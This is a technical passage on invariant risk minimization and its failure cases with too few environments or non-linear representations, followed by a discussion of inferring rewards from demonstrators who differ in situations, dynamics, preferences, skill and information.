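The linear guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues describes predictors that satisfy the constraint, but it doesn't show what the objective selects when there are too few environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) answers that question for a simple classification model with unlimited data.

In their model, the label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Think of it as braking or not braking. There are two groups of features:

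- The invariant features z_c have a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in each coordinate. These numbers are the same in every environment.
- The nuisance features z_e have d_e coordinates, with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e². Both numbers can change from one environment to another.

The learner observes x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. The learner is meant to find the "optimal invariant predictor", which ignores z_e and weights z_c by 2μ_c/σ_c², with an intercept of log(η/(1 − η)). No other predictor has a lower worst-case risk when the nuisance features z_e can shift arbitrarily.

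Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the data would look the same whether z_c caused y or y caused z_c, so recovering the optimal invariant predictor doesn't show that its features cause y. For example, z_c would include a dashboard lamp wired the same way in every car, even if the lamp were an effect of y.

For linear f and Φ, they prove that the optimal invariant predictor optimises the IRM objective if and only if the number of environments E exceeds d_e. If E > d_e and the environments meet mild non-degeneracy conditions, every representation that satisfies the constraint with a nonzero classifier uses no nuisance features. If E ≤ d_e and the nuisance means are linearly independent, some representation that uses nuisance features satisfies the constraint and has strictly lower risk than the optimal invariant predictor, so it scores better on the IRM objective.

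The proof works by counting equations. Suppose the representation includes a weighted sum of the nuisance features, p·z_e, where p is a unit vector. The best coefficient on this sum is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e², which is the same in every environment if p·μ_e = σ_e²·μ̃ with the same number μ̃ in each. Each environment contributes one linear equation, and p has d_e coordinates to adjust. A solution exists if the means are linearly independent and there are no more equations than coordinates.

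Two environments and two nuisance features are enough to show the problem. Suppose the nuisance means are (1, 0) in one environment and (0, 1) in the other, with all variances equal to 1. Each nuisance feature on its own violates the constraint, because it predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. But the direction p = (1, 1)/√2 has a dot product of 1/√2 with each mean, so the best coefficient is √2, or about 1.41, in both environments. This combined feature satisfies the constraint exactly, although it is made up entirely of nuisance features.

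Suppose the two labels are equally common and there is one invariant feature, with mean 0.5y and variance 1. In a new environment the nuisance mean is (−1, −1). Its product with p is −√2, so the best coefficient there would be about −2.83, and the learned coefficient has the wrong sign. The accuracies are as follows.

| Features used | Both training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69% | 69% |
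| Nuisance direction only | 76% | 8% |
| Both | 81% | 19% |

All three predictors satisfy the constraint, and the one that IRM is supposed to find has the lowest training accuracy. A third training environment with nuisance mean (1, 1) would solve the problem. A linear representation would have to map (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the same value, which requires zero weight on both nuisance features. A third mean of (0.5, 0.5) would not help, since its dot product with p is again 1/√2. The non-degeneracy conditions rule out such cases, where the new mean lies on the line through the other two.

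The table's second row illustrates another of their theorems. When E ≤ d_e, a predictor that uses only nuisance features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor. This happens in every environment where σ_e·μ̃ exceeds the length of μ_c divided by σ_c, provided that the labels are not too unbalanced. In the example, these two quantities are 0.71 and 0.5. The condition is easier to meet when there are far fewer environments than nuisance dimensions.

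Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated data with three invariant and six nuisance dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8% using the nuisance features, but the test data reversed the nuisance features' correlation with the label. Across five runs, IRM did about as badly as ERM on the reversed data when trained on up to six environments, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution without careful tuning of λ and the learning rate.

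If each demonstrator is one environment, a linear learner needs more demonstrators than there are nuisance dimensions, and the demonstrators must differ along all of those dimensions. This may be feasible for a short table of measurements, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the number of nuisance dimensions in complex data such as images to far exceed the number of environments.

### Non-linear representations

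Having enough environments does not guarantee that the practical penalty will also solve the problem for neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that behaves well on nearly all the training data and badly elsewhere.

If all nuisance variances are 1, most points in d_e dimensions lie about √d_e from their mean. The construction places a ball with a slightly larger radius around each training mean and around its mirror image, which is the mean for the opposite label. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them. The classifier on top is the one ERM would choose given all the features.

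A number ε > 1 sets the size of the balls, whose radius is √(ε·d_e). The predictor then matches the optimal invariant predictor on all but a fraction p of the training data, where

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With 100 nuisance dimensions and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. The penalty is on the order of p², multiplied by a factor that grows with d_e and the average squared length of the means. On the few points outside the balls, the predictor predicts as ERM would, which lowers its training risk. It can therefore score better on the objective than the intended predictor, even though the two would rarely differ on ordinary samples.

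The predictor fails in a new environment whose nuisance mean is far from all the training means. If the distance is at least (√ε + δ)·√d_e for some δ > 0, the predictor matches the ERM solution on all but a fraction q of the new data, where q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π). With E = 10 environments, d_e = 100 dimensions, ε = 2 and δ = 3, the required distance is about 44 and q is about 0.0005. The predictor therefore uses the nuisance features, which it was supposed to ignore, on more than 99.9% of the new cases.

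If the correlations also reverse, the error rate exceeds 0.975 − q. This result also requires ERM's nuisance coefficients to be reasonably predictive in every training environment, and the reversed nuisance signal to be strong enough to outweigh the invariant features. Similar results hold for several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in risk between environments.

The theorem shows what the objective permits. It doesn't show that gradient descent on a neural network would find a representation built from high-dimensional balls, and Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction relies on environments that overlap so little that the representation can memorise them. But it means that a low training loss and a tiny penalty, even together, are no evidence of good performance far from the training data. Training environments that cover the whole range of possible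 conditions would provide a guarantee, but Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that ERM should then do just as well.

### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a different fault, which appears even with plenty of environments and unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, X₁ for the digit's shape and X₂ for its colour. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ equals Y except that it flips with probability α, and X₂ equals Y except that it flips with probability β. Only β changes between environments.

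With α = 0.25 and training values of 0.1 and 0.2 for β, as in the original test, the practical method correctly ignores X₂ and predicts 0.5 when X₁ = 1 and −0.5 when X₁ = −1. Kamath and colleagues then set α to 0.1 and trained with β at 0.2 and 0.25, so that shape became the more reliable feature. This should make the problem easier. The table shows the squared loss, halved as in their paper, at the exact optimum of each method's objective.

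| Predictor | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical constraint | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The practical version does worse than ERM in the test environment because it relies more on colour. Its constraint requires only that no rescaling of the predictions reduces the loss. The learned predictor outputs 0.956 when both bits are 1, and 0.294 when X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1. The corresponding correct averages of Y are 0.946 and 0.385 when β = 0.2, and 0.929 and 0.5 when β = 0.25. In both environments, the first prediction is too high and the second too low, and these errors cancel out in the rescaling constraint. The full constraint rejects this predictor because a classifier that could adjust each prediction separately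 would do so differently in the two environments.

Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. For squared error, the practical constraint is E[Φ(X)²] = E[Φ(X)·Y], and both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal for two values of β, they are equal for all values. The method selects a different predictor only if the average β in training rises to about 0.29. A stronger penalty does not help either, because raising λ moves the solution smoothly from the ERM predictor towards the worse one.

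The failure was milder in experiments with neural networks on coloured digits. IRM lost its earlier advantage over ERM, and the two had about the same test loss in the new setting. IRM fell behind more visibly with a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

When enforced exactly, the practical constraint is also sensitive to noise from finite samples. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the constraint leads to the right answer and changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005, roughly as sampling noise would. Only the predictor that always outputs zero then satisfied the constraint exactly. A moderate λ tolerates such noise, but there is no established way to choose λ without data from the test environment.

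### When invariance helps

The case for IRM is strongest where ERM would fail even with unlimited data. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples the two methods need under different kinds of distribution shift.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between environments, but the average of Y given the whole input stays the same. ERM and IRM then approach the same correct predictor, and neither has a real advantage. With H candidate predictors and losses of at most L, ERM needs (8L²/ν²)·log(2H/δ) examples to come within ν of the lowest risk with probability 1 − δ. For large H, IRM needs (8L²/ν²)·log(4H/δ), which is about 4% more with a million candidates and δ = 0.05.

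The result changes if the input contains effects of the target, or features that share a hidden cause with it. ERM uses these features no matter how much data it has. IRM can get arbitrarily close to the right predictor, but halving the remaining distance takes about 16 times as many examples. The proof covers linear and polynomial models. Ahuja and colleagues later corrected an error in the linear part without changing the main findings. The proof also assumes a version of linear general position. The number of environments needed grows like nᵖ for a polynomial of degree p in n input variables, so a quadratic model with 100 inputs could need on the order of 10,000 environments.

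In experiments on four variants of Colored MNIST, with up to 60,000 training examples, IRM and ERM performed about equally well under covariate shift, and IRM did better on the other three variants. Where a hidden common cause linked colour to the label, IRM's error was 0.45 and ERM's was 0.7. IRM was therefore only slightly better than random guessing, which would give an error of 0.5.

This suggests that IRM could be useful for imitation when the recordings contain not only what demonstrators respond to but also consequences of their actions or traces of something hidden that influenced them, as is common in recordings of people at work. A driver's action is a response to what she sees, so if the recordings contain everything that drivers respond to, and all drivers respond alike, the shift between drivers is covariate shift. Behavioural cloning with ordinary training then needs no invariance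 penalty, given enough data from the relevant conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about labels that people assign to images.

The value of an invariant predictor also depends on where it will be used. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, define success as the lowest possible risk in the worst environment. They prove that an invariant feature h(X) achieves this if it meets their controllability condition. The condition requires every possible environment to have a modified version, also among the possible environments, in which the rest of the input gives no information about Y beyond what h(X) already gives.

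The paper's example is naming the animal in a photograph. Let h(X) be the animal's appearance. For any outdoor picture, a photographer could recreate the light and wind in a studio and photograph the same animal against a green screen. The background then carries no information about the animal, so the condition holds as long as studio pictures are among the possible inputs. If the system will only see animals in their natural habitats, the background always helps, and a predictor that ignores it is less accurate than it could be. If the possible environments include total darkness, appearance stops being invariant, because every picture taken there is black.

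Koyama and Yamaguchi choose the invariant feature h(X) that carries the most information about Y. The result is optimal if at least one invariant feature meets the controllability condition and all invariant features are functions of a single invariant feature.

An example from Kamath and colleagues shows why the last requirement is needed. They construct environments, each described by a number θ between −1/6 and 1/3, in which X₁ and X₂ are each invariant predictors of Y but the two together are not. The predictor based on X₁ always has a loss of 0.47, and the one based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks X₂, which does worse than X₁ wherever θ is positive. The losses differ only slightly here, but the problem would remain with perfect data and exact optimisation, because two different invariances hold and the wrong one gives the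 lower training loss.

Kamath and colleagues also have a more encouraging result about the full constraint. Suppose the inputs and targets take finitely many values, and their probabilities are an analytic function of some underlying parameters (one that a power series describes around every point). Then almost any two environments are enough to determine all the invariant predictors for the whole family. If the probabilities are merely continuous in those parameters, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can change differently outside the range the learner has seen. Two demonstrators could therefore be enough in principle, but only under a strong assumption about how all the others vary.

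### Recent work on environments and penalties

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reports simulations with 2 to 10 environments and 50 or 200 observations in each. Invariance-based methods recovered the exact set of invariant features more often when there were more environments and when the environments differed more strongly. They also improved substantially with more data.

Sample size can also be a hard limit. In the work on invariant sets described in the previous section, Patel shows that recovering the direct causes requires enough data to distinguish invariant sets from nearly invariant ones. Until the estimation error is smaller than the difference between the two, the test accepts sets that are not invariant, and tuning the method cannot fix this.

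Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, shows that for ERM to reach a given error with E environments, each environment must supply at least A/E + B examples, where A and B depend on the target error and the complexity of the model. If A were 1,000 and B were 50, ten environments would need 150 examples each and a hundred would need 60, but the requirement would stay above 50 however many environments there were. A few seconds from each of thousands of demonstrators may therefore be inadequate. These bounds concern prediction error, so meeting them would not show that a model had found the causes.

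Adding environments also does not help if none of them varies the spurious feature, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The identical lamps in the two-city example were such a case.

The penalties themselves also differ in how they suppress a spurious feature. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this with methods from the physics of phase transitions. They study a model that has one feature with predictive signal a, sensitivity γ to the environment, loss curvature m and weight decay μ (a standard penalty on large parameters). The weight that the model gives the feature is

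( |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)) ) / (m + λ₄γ),

or zero if the numerator is negative. The numbers λ₂ and λ₄ are the strengths of two kinds of penalty, one quadratic in the model's parameters and one quartic. With a = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, the weight without either penalty is 0.4. Raising λ₂ to 2.4 removes the feature entirely. Raising λ₄ to 9 reduces its weight to 0.04, and raising it to 99 leaves 0.004, so the feature never quite disappears.

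For small weights, IRM's penalty behaves like λ₄, shrinking a spurious feature gradually without eliminating it at any finite strength. At large strengths, higher-order terms can make the weight change erratically or drop sharply, which may help explain why λ is so hard to tune. Wang and colleagues confirmed these patterns in small linear models and in neural networks. Some other penalties, such as those that match average features across environments, act more like λ₂ and can remove a feature completely.

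However, a penalty that removes features at a finite strength can also remove useful ones. In the experiments, the penalty harmed useful features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192, because noise made them look sensitive to the environment. Versions given the true sensitivities kept the useful features and suppressed the spurious one. A learner doesn't have these values, and Wang and colleagues note that correlations from finitely many training environments cannot determine them uniquely without further assumptions about the causal structure.

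## What stays the same when demonstrators differ

The theorems on invariance assume that environments differ while the target's mechanism stays fixed. Demonstrators differ in many ways at once, and some of these differences change the reward that the learner is meant to recover. So we need to know how the demonstrators differ before asking whether invariance reveals a reward.

### Five kinds of difference

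In each row of the table, the demonstrators differ in only one respect. The last column shows whether that difference acts like a valid intervention, meaning one that does not change the target's mechanism.

| Demonstrators differ in | Action given the recorded state | Reward | Leaves the target's mechanism alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations met | fixed | fixed | Yes, for both targets |
| Dynamics faced | changes | fixed | For the reward; for the action only if the recordings include the dynamics |
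| Preferences | changes | changes | For neither target |
| Skill or bias | changes | fixed | For the reward only |
| Information | changes | fixed | For the reward; for the action only if the recordings include the information |

**Situations.** Two drivers with the same car, skill and values respond to a pedestrian in the same way, even if one lives in a town with more pedestrians. Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023) built an imitation method for a case like this in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*. They assume that each observation combines a state, which contains the causes of the action, with noise such as background scenery, and that environments differ only through interventions on the noise. States and actions then have the same distributions in every environment, so ICP would accept the empty set and report no causes. Their method instead learns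 a shared representation that preserves the dynamics, helps predict the action and is independent of the noise. If it succeeds, it finds the causes of the action without relying on an intersection. It never estimates a reward, so ice on the road would belong in the representation whether or not anyone cares about ice.

**Dynamics.** The drivers with winter and ordinary tyres belong here. They act differently given ice alone, but alike given both ice and tyre type.

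**Preferences.** *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan et al., 2026) describes commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently. When a train line closes, they choose different new routes. Switching from one commuter to another changes the reward, and usually the policy too. An invariance test on their actions would therefore reject even the true causes, as it did in the two cities where drivers responded differently to pedestrians.

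**Skill or bias.** *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share one reward but discount the future at different rates. In the winter example, going fast on ice is worth 0.7γ and going slowly is worth γ². A driver with γ = 0.9 slows down (0.63 against 0.81), while one with γ = 0.6 does not (0.42 against 0.36). A learner that ignored this difference in patience would wrongly infer that the two drivers value different things.

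Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, handle unequal skill by giving each demonstrator a declared bound on how far they fall short of the best possible return. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within their bound. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. With enough coverage, the set can come close to the set of rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. A constant reward always remains in the set because it makes every policy optimal, and a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

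Without some assumption about demonstrators' skill, we cannot infer even the sign of the reward from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R). Every planner has an opposite that produces the same policy from −R as the original does from R. Someone who perfectly maximises R therefore acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −R. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are about equally complex. Adding demonstrators does not help either, because if several people share R but have different planners, their behaviour fits equally well with a shared −R and the opposite planner for each person.

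**Information.** Suppose a driver cannot see whether the road is icy and believes it is with probability q. Going fast is worth 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.29q) and going slowly is worth 0.81, so going fast is better only if q is below about 0.31. On the same road and with the same reward, a driver who has heard a frost warning and puts q at 0.5 slows down, while one who has missed the warning and puts q at 0.2 goes fast.

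The reward can also depend on features missing from the data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models an expert who knows some variables that the data omit, such as seasonal patterns, and whose reward depends directly on them. In that case, no selection from the recorded features could include every reward feature.

People also find beliefs and preferences hard to tell apart. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants explained an agent's choice of where to eat without knowing its preferences or whether its beliefs were accurate. Explanations based on false beliefs and explanations based on preferences both received higher ratings than those based on time inconsistency.

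Uncertainty can be useful, though, if the learner knows what the demonstrator believes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that preferences can be easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain. For example, if a crash is worth −1 to the driver instead of 0, she still goes fast on a road she knows is dry and slowly on one she knows is icy, so her choices on those roads don't show how much she minds a crash. But she now slows down once q exceeds 0.14 instead of 0.31, and a learner that observed this threshold could tell the two values apart.

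In three of the five rows, the reward stays fixed while the action changes. This suggests looking for invariance in the reward instead of the action. But nobody records the reward, so the learner needs a model that connects the reward to behaviour.

### Invariance applied to the reward

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) make this connection with maximum-entropy IRL in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. When each action has only one possible outcome, this model makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

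They attach a yes-or-no optimality label O to every transition, which equals 1 if the transition is at expert level:

P(O = 1 | s, a) ∝ exp(r(s, a)).

The optimality label turns the reward into a conditional probability, which is the kind of quantity that invariance methods test. But nobody measures the label separately. In practice, a transition is labeled optimal because it appears in a demonstration.

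Their causal diagram contains the state, the action, the next state, the label, an index E for the expert, and a hidden variable that may vary with E. The aim is to block every non-causal connection between E and the label. Knowing the value of a collider, a variable that two others influence, can create such a connection. On the farm where a timer runs the sprinkler, for example, the sprinkler and rain are unrelated, but both make the pavement slippery. If the pavement is slippery and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler has probably been running.

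Ovinnikov and colleagues divide the features of a transition into causal and non-causal ones. They argue that conditioning on a non-causal feature that is a collider creates a spurious link between the expert and the label. Selection bias can cause this. If most of the pooled trips come from one person, that person's favourite places appear often among the transitions labelled optimal, and ordinary IRL learns to reward visiting them. The next state can also be a collider if we assume that the label influences it or if the reward ignores the action.

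To remove these links, the method keeps each expert's data separate and treats the differences between experts as interventions on the distribution of trajectories. The paper allows experts to differ in their dynamics, starting states or reward preferences, and then works with differences in preferences. It assumes that P(O | s, a) is the same for all experts despite these differences.

If expert e maximises a personal reward r_e, the label for that expert follows exp(r_e(s, a)), which changes with e. A difference in preferences therefore changes the target's equation, so ICP's guarantee does not apply.

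### The penalty for maximum-entropy IRL

The IRM penalty applies here with little change. Let φ(ξ) be the features of trajectory ξ, summed over its steps, and let ψ·φ(ξ) be its total reward. As in IRMv1, the method fixes ψ at 1, lets a neural network learn φ, and penalises a squared gradient with respect to ψ. Here the gradient is that of each expert's average log-likelihood.

The log-likelihood of a trajectory is

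log p(ξ) = ψ·φ(ξ) − log Z(ψ),

where Z(ψ) is the sum of exp(ψ·φ) over all possible trajectories. The gradient of the first term is φ(ξ). The gradient of log Z(ψ) is the average of φ under the model, because differentiating weights each trajectory's features by its probability. Averaging over the demonstrations of expert e gives Proposition 1 of the paper:

penalty for e = ‖ average φ in e's demonstrations − average φ under the model ‖².

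Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL closes this gap for the pooled data. The penalty pushes the learner to close it for every expert at once.

Now suppose all the experts have the same starting points and dynamics. The model then predicts one distribution of trajectories for all of them, with average m. If the penalty is zero for every expert, each expert's average equals m, so all the experts have the same average.

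With n experts, the total penalty has two parts. The first is n times the squared gap between m and the mean of the experts' averages, and fitting the reward can close this gap. The second is the sum of the squared differences between each expert's average and that mean. It depends only on the demonstrations and the features, so the learner can remove it only by shrinking or changing the features.

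### Three commuters

Three hypothetical commuters start from the same station and can take the same streets. On every trip, they all reach the office, where they climb one flight of stairs because the building has no lift. Half of the routes pass the river. The first commuter takes one of these routes on 90% of trips, the second on 50% and the third on 10%.

| Average per trip | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum of squared differences from the mean | Survives zero penalty | Who values it |
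|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the office | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | everyone |
| Flights of stairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | nobody |
| Passes the river | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.32 | no | perhaps Ana |

This is an inference from Proposition 1, and Ovinnikov and colleagues do not discuss this case. It is also slightly idealised, because if the model allows trips that end elsewhere, matching an average of exactly 1 requires an ever larger reward, so the penalty approaches zero without reaching it.

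The method drops the river feature, although Ana may love the river. Maximum-entropy IRL fitted only to her trips would give passing the river a reward of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The same calculation gives 0 for Ben and −2.2 for Cleo.

Dropping it is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the data contain 40 trips by Ana, 10 by Ben and 1 by Cleo. About 81% of the pooled trips then pass the river, so ordinary IRL would infer a reward of about 1.4 for passing it, because Ana recorded the most trips. The penalty corrects for this. The paper's gridworld also has three groups of routes of very unequal size, and the penalised reward reflected the different routes.

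The claim that commuters value the stairs is harder to justify. Suppose the learner gives a total reward of 4 to a trip that reaches the office. It could assign all 4 to arriving, all 4 to the stairs, or 2 to each, and each recorded trip would have the same probability in all three cases. If it assigns 2 to each and the building then gets a lift, the learned policy takes the stairs e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the lift, or on 88% of trips. For commuters with no preference between the stairs and the lift, the same model predicts 50%.

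Ovinnikov and colleagues have a reply to the objection about the river. All the experts perform the same task well, so they must at least partly optimise the same underlying reward, and the method is meant to recover this shared part. On this view, the label means "optimal for the shared reward", and personal tastes only affect which good trajectories appear in the data. Recovering the shared reward is a reasonable aim for a system that will serve people whose tastes it doesn't know. This aim makes dropping the river intentional, but it doesn't explain why the stairs should count. It also means the learned reward may omit most of what matters to any one commuter.

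Equal averages are also an imperfect test of what people share. If the three commuters passed the river on 90%, 70% and 60% of trips, their rewards for it would be about 2.2, 0.8 and 0.4. All three like the river, but their averages differ, so requiring a penalty of zero would still rule the river out.

The test can also keep too much, because the network can combine features. If a route passes a park exactly when it avoids the river, the commuters see the park on 10%, 50% and 90% of trips. The river and park counts then add up to one per trip for every commuter, so the combined feature passes the test. It might reflect a shared love of scenery, or only the layout of the streets. In general, requiring equal averages across n experts imposes only n − 1 linear equations on the weights of d features. At least d − n + 1 independent combinations therefore pass, which is 8 for three commuters and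 ten features.

Equal averages are no longer the right condition when the commuters live in different places, because two people who like the river equally will pass it at different rates if only one lives beside it. A model that simulated each person's starting point and streets would predict a different average for each, and a single reward could then match all the observed averages.

### Keeping the rewards separate

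The learner can instead estimate a separate reward for each demonstrator. The method of Tran and colleagues does this for N people who share the same dynamics. It represents each person's action preferences in every state as a weighted sum of k shared basis functions, with k much smaller than N. So a commuter doesn't need to visit every part of the network, as long as others do and the combined data cover the shared structure. The computationally demanding step, turning policies into rewards, runs only k times instead of N. With 128 people, the method ran up to 13 times faster than one that handled each person separately.

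This would preserve Ana's taste for the river, but it assumes that the learner knows who made each trip and that the people's policies share a low-dimensional structure. Because many rewards explain each policy, the method also needs a normalisation to choose among them. It requires that, in every state, a fixed weighted average of the rewards for the available actions is the same known number for everyone. This rules out the possibility that one commuter enjoys being beside the river more than another, whatever either of them does there.

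### Data without demonstrator labels

Many datasets do not record who gave each demonstration. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that without such labels or other assumptions, a learner cannot identify invariant features from pooled data. Their example has two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, a label Y, and two environments of equal size. Two different processes could have generated the data:

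- X₁ determines Y, with 75% reliability. X₂ responds to Y and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X₂ determines Y, with 85% reliability. X₁ responds to Y and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

When the environments are mixed, the two processes give the same data, even though the invariant feature is X₁ in one and X₂ in the other. In each process, both features match Y in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ matches in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

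Colored MNIST follows the process in which X₁ determines Y, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. Lin and colleagues also built a dataset from the other process, so that colour determined the label. EIIL, which tries to infer the environments itself, reached a test accuracy of 67.2% on Colored MNIST but only 17.8% on the new dataset. IRM, which was given the true environment labels, reached 66.4% and 84.7%. EIIL's success on Colored MNIST therefore depended on a built-in assumption that happened to suit that dataset.

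Side information, such as the time or place of each recording, can replace the missing labels. ZIN learns to divide the data using this information, choosing the division that makes the invariance penalty as large as possible. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some regularity assumptions, two conditions are both necessary and sufficient for it to find the right features:

- Given the invariant features, the side information says nothing more about the target.
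- For every spurious feature, some division based on the side information changes how that feature relates to the target.

One test of ZIN used photographs of celebrities. The task was to predict whether the person was smiling, and gender was a spurious clue. ERM's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%. ZIN did no better with one additional annotation, such as whether the person looked young, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% using the actual gender annotations.

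For driving logs, the side information could be the date or each car's depot. If drivers at different depots face different traffic but drive alike, the depot may satisfy the first condition. But if the drivers also have different preferences, the depot helps predict the action even when the features are known, and the condition fails. So using unlabelled data does not avoid the problem of differing preferences.

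Another approach is to sort the demonstrations into groups by behaviour and fit a separate reward to each group. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) reviews several such methods. Some alternate between assigning demonstrations to groups and updating each group's reward, while others also infer the number of groups. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 20 unlabelled paths across a small grid, half from a simulated walker that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks. Their algorithm estimates each group's preferences and the constraints that both groups obey.

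Groups formed in this way are suitable for describing different preferences, but not as environments for an invariance test. Lin and colleagues show that their first condition fails if the grouping encodes the target. In an extreme case, we could put every frame in which a driver brakes into one group and all other frames into another. Pedestrians would then have no effect on braking within either group. The probability of braking given a pedestrian would be 1 in one group and 0 in the other, so the test would reject a true cause because of how we sorted the data.

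### Habits that every demonstrator shares

Even perfect labels do not help when a spurious feature relates to the target in the same way under every available division, as the identical dashboard lamps did in the two cities. Lin and colleagues prove that including such a feature improves a model's score under their method, because it lowers the prediction error without increasing the penalty. The stairs in the commuter example are stable in the same way.

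Shared avoidance causes the same confusion. In the grid experiment, neither walker could enter the water, and the algorithm correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden. But it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither walker had any reason to visit. Shah and colleagues attribute this to limited coverage. More paths from the same two kinds of walker might fix some of these errors, but tiles that neither kind has a reason to visit would stay ambiguous. A third kind of walker whose route crossed those tiles would show that they are allowed. Similarly, if everyone in a dataset of human demonstrations follows the same custom, recording more people from the same population may not expose it.

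### What diverse policies do identify

Some recent papers prove that diverse behaviour identifies hidden structure in the state of the world or its dynamics. They don't show that it identifies what anyone wants, so they don't offer a way around these limits.

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi et al., 2025) studies an agent that practises many "skills", each represented by a direction z in a d-dimensional space. An encoder φ turns each observation into features, and a classifier predicts which skill the agent was using from two consecutive observations, o and o′, scoring each skill by (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z. The policies are diverse if an ideal classifier could always recover the skill. If the skills also span all d dimensions and the changes in state follow a particular distribution around each z, the learned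 features are a linear map of the true state, φ(o) = As, where s is the state and A is a matrix.

The decision problem in this theorem has no external reward. The algorithm rewards each skill for moving in its own direction, which makes the skills distinguishable but doesn't represent anyone's goal. If A is invertible, any reward that is linear in the true state is also linear in the learned features, so the representation doesn't rule out any of these rewards. Individual features also don't have to match meaningful quantities, because A can, for example, mix position with speed.

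Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, use diversity to identify dynamics. A model might wrongly learn that a car accelerates because the car beside it moves, when both are responding to a green light. To address this, they replace each agent's expert policy with a mixture that takes an independent random action with probability σ and follows the expert policy otherwise. This weakens the link between actions and hidden intentions, so the learner can identify the effects of the actions themselves. In the paper's experiments, errors in the learned dynamics fell as σ rose. Across 1,240 trained models, the quality of the learned causal graph no longer predicted performance under new conditions once σ was held fixed.

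This supports using interventions, but the researchers designed these interventions, which had a known strength and no connection to the agents' intentions. Ghosh and colleagues treat those intentions as a source of confounding that their method does not need to model. A learner would have to estimate the intentions to find out what the demonstrators value.

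## Recovering a reward from several experts

An invariance test compares how features relate to demonstrators' actions. A learner that knows the dynamics each demonstrator faces can instead write equations for how a reward would produce each person's behaviour, and solve them for the reward. If the demonstrators share that reward, each new set of circumstances adds equations. It is now well understood when these equations have a single solution. The conditions imply that no number of demonstrators can show whether a feature is valued or spurious if nobody's actions affect it, as with the weather.

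### One demonstrator fits many rewards

The theory assumes a demonstrator who takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Better actions are more likely, and a higher temperature λ makes the choices noisier. This policy maximises the discounted reward plus λ times the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of each choice, so the literature calls such demonstrators entropy-regularised.

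Let V(s) be the long-run value of being in state s. The policy then satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

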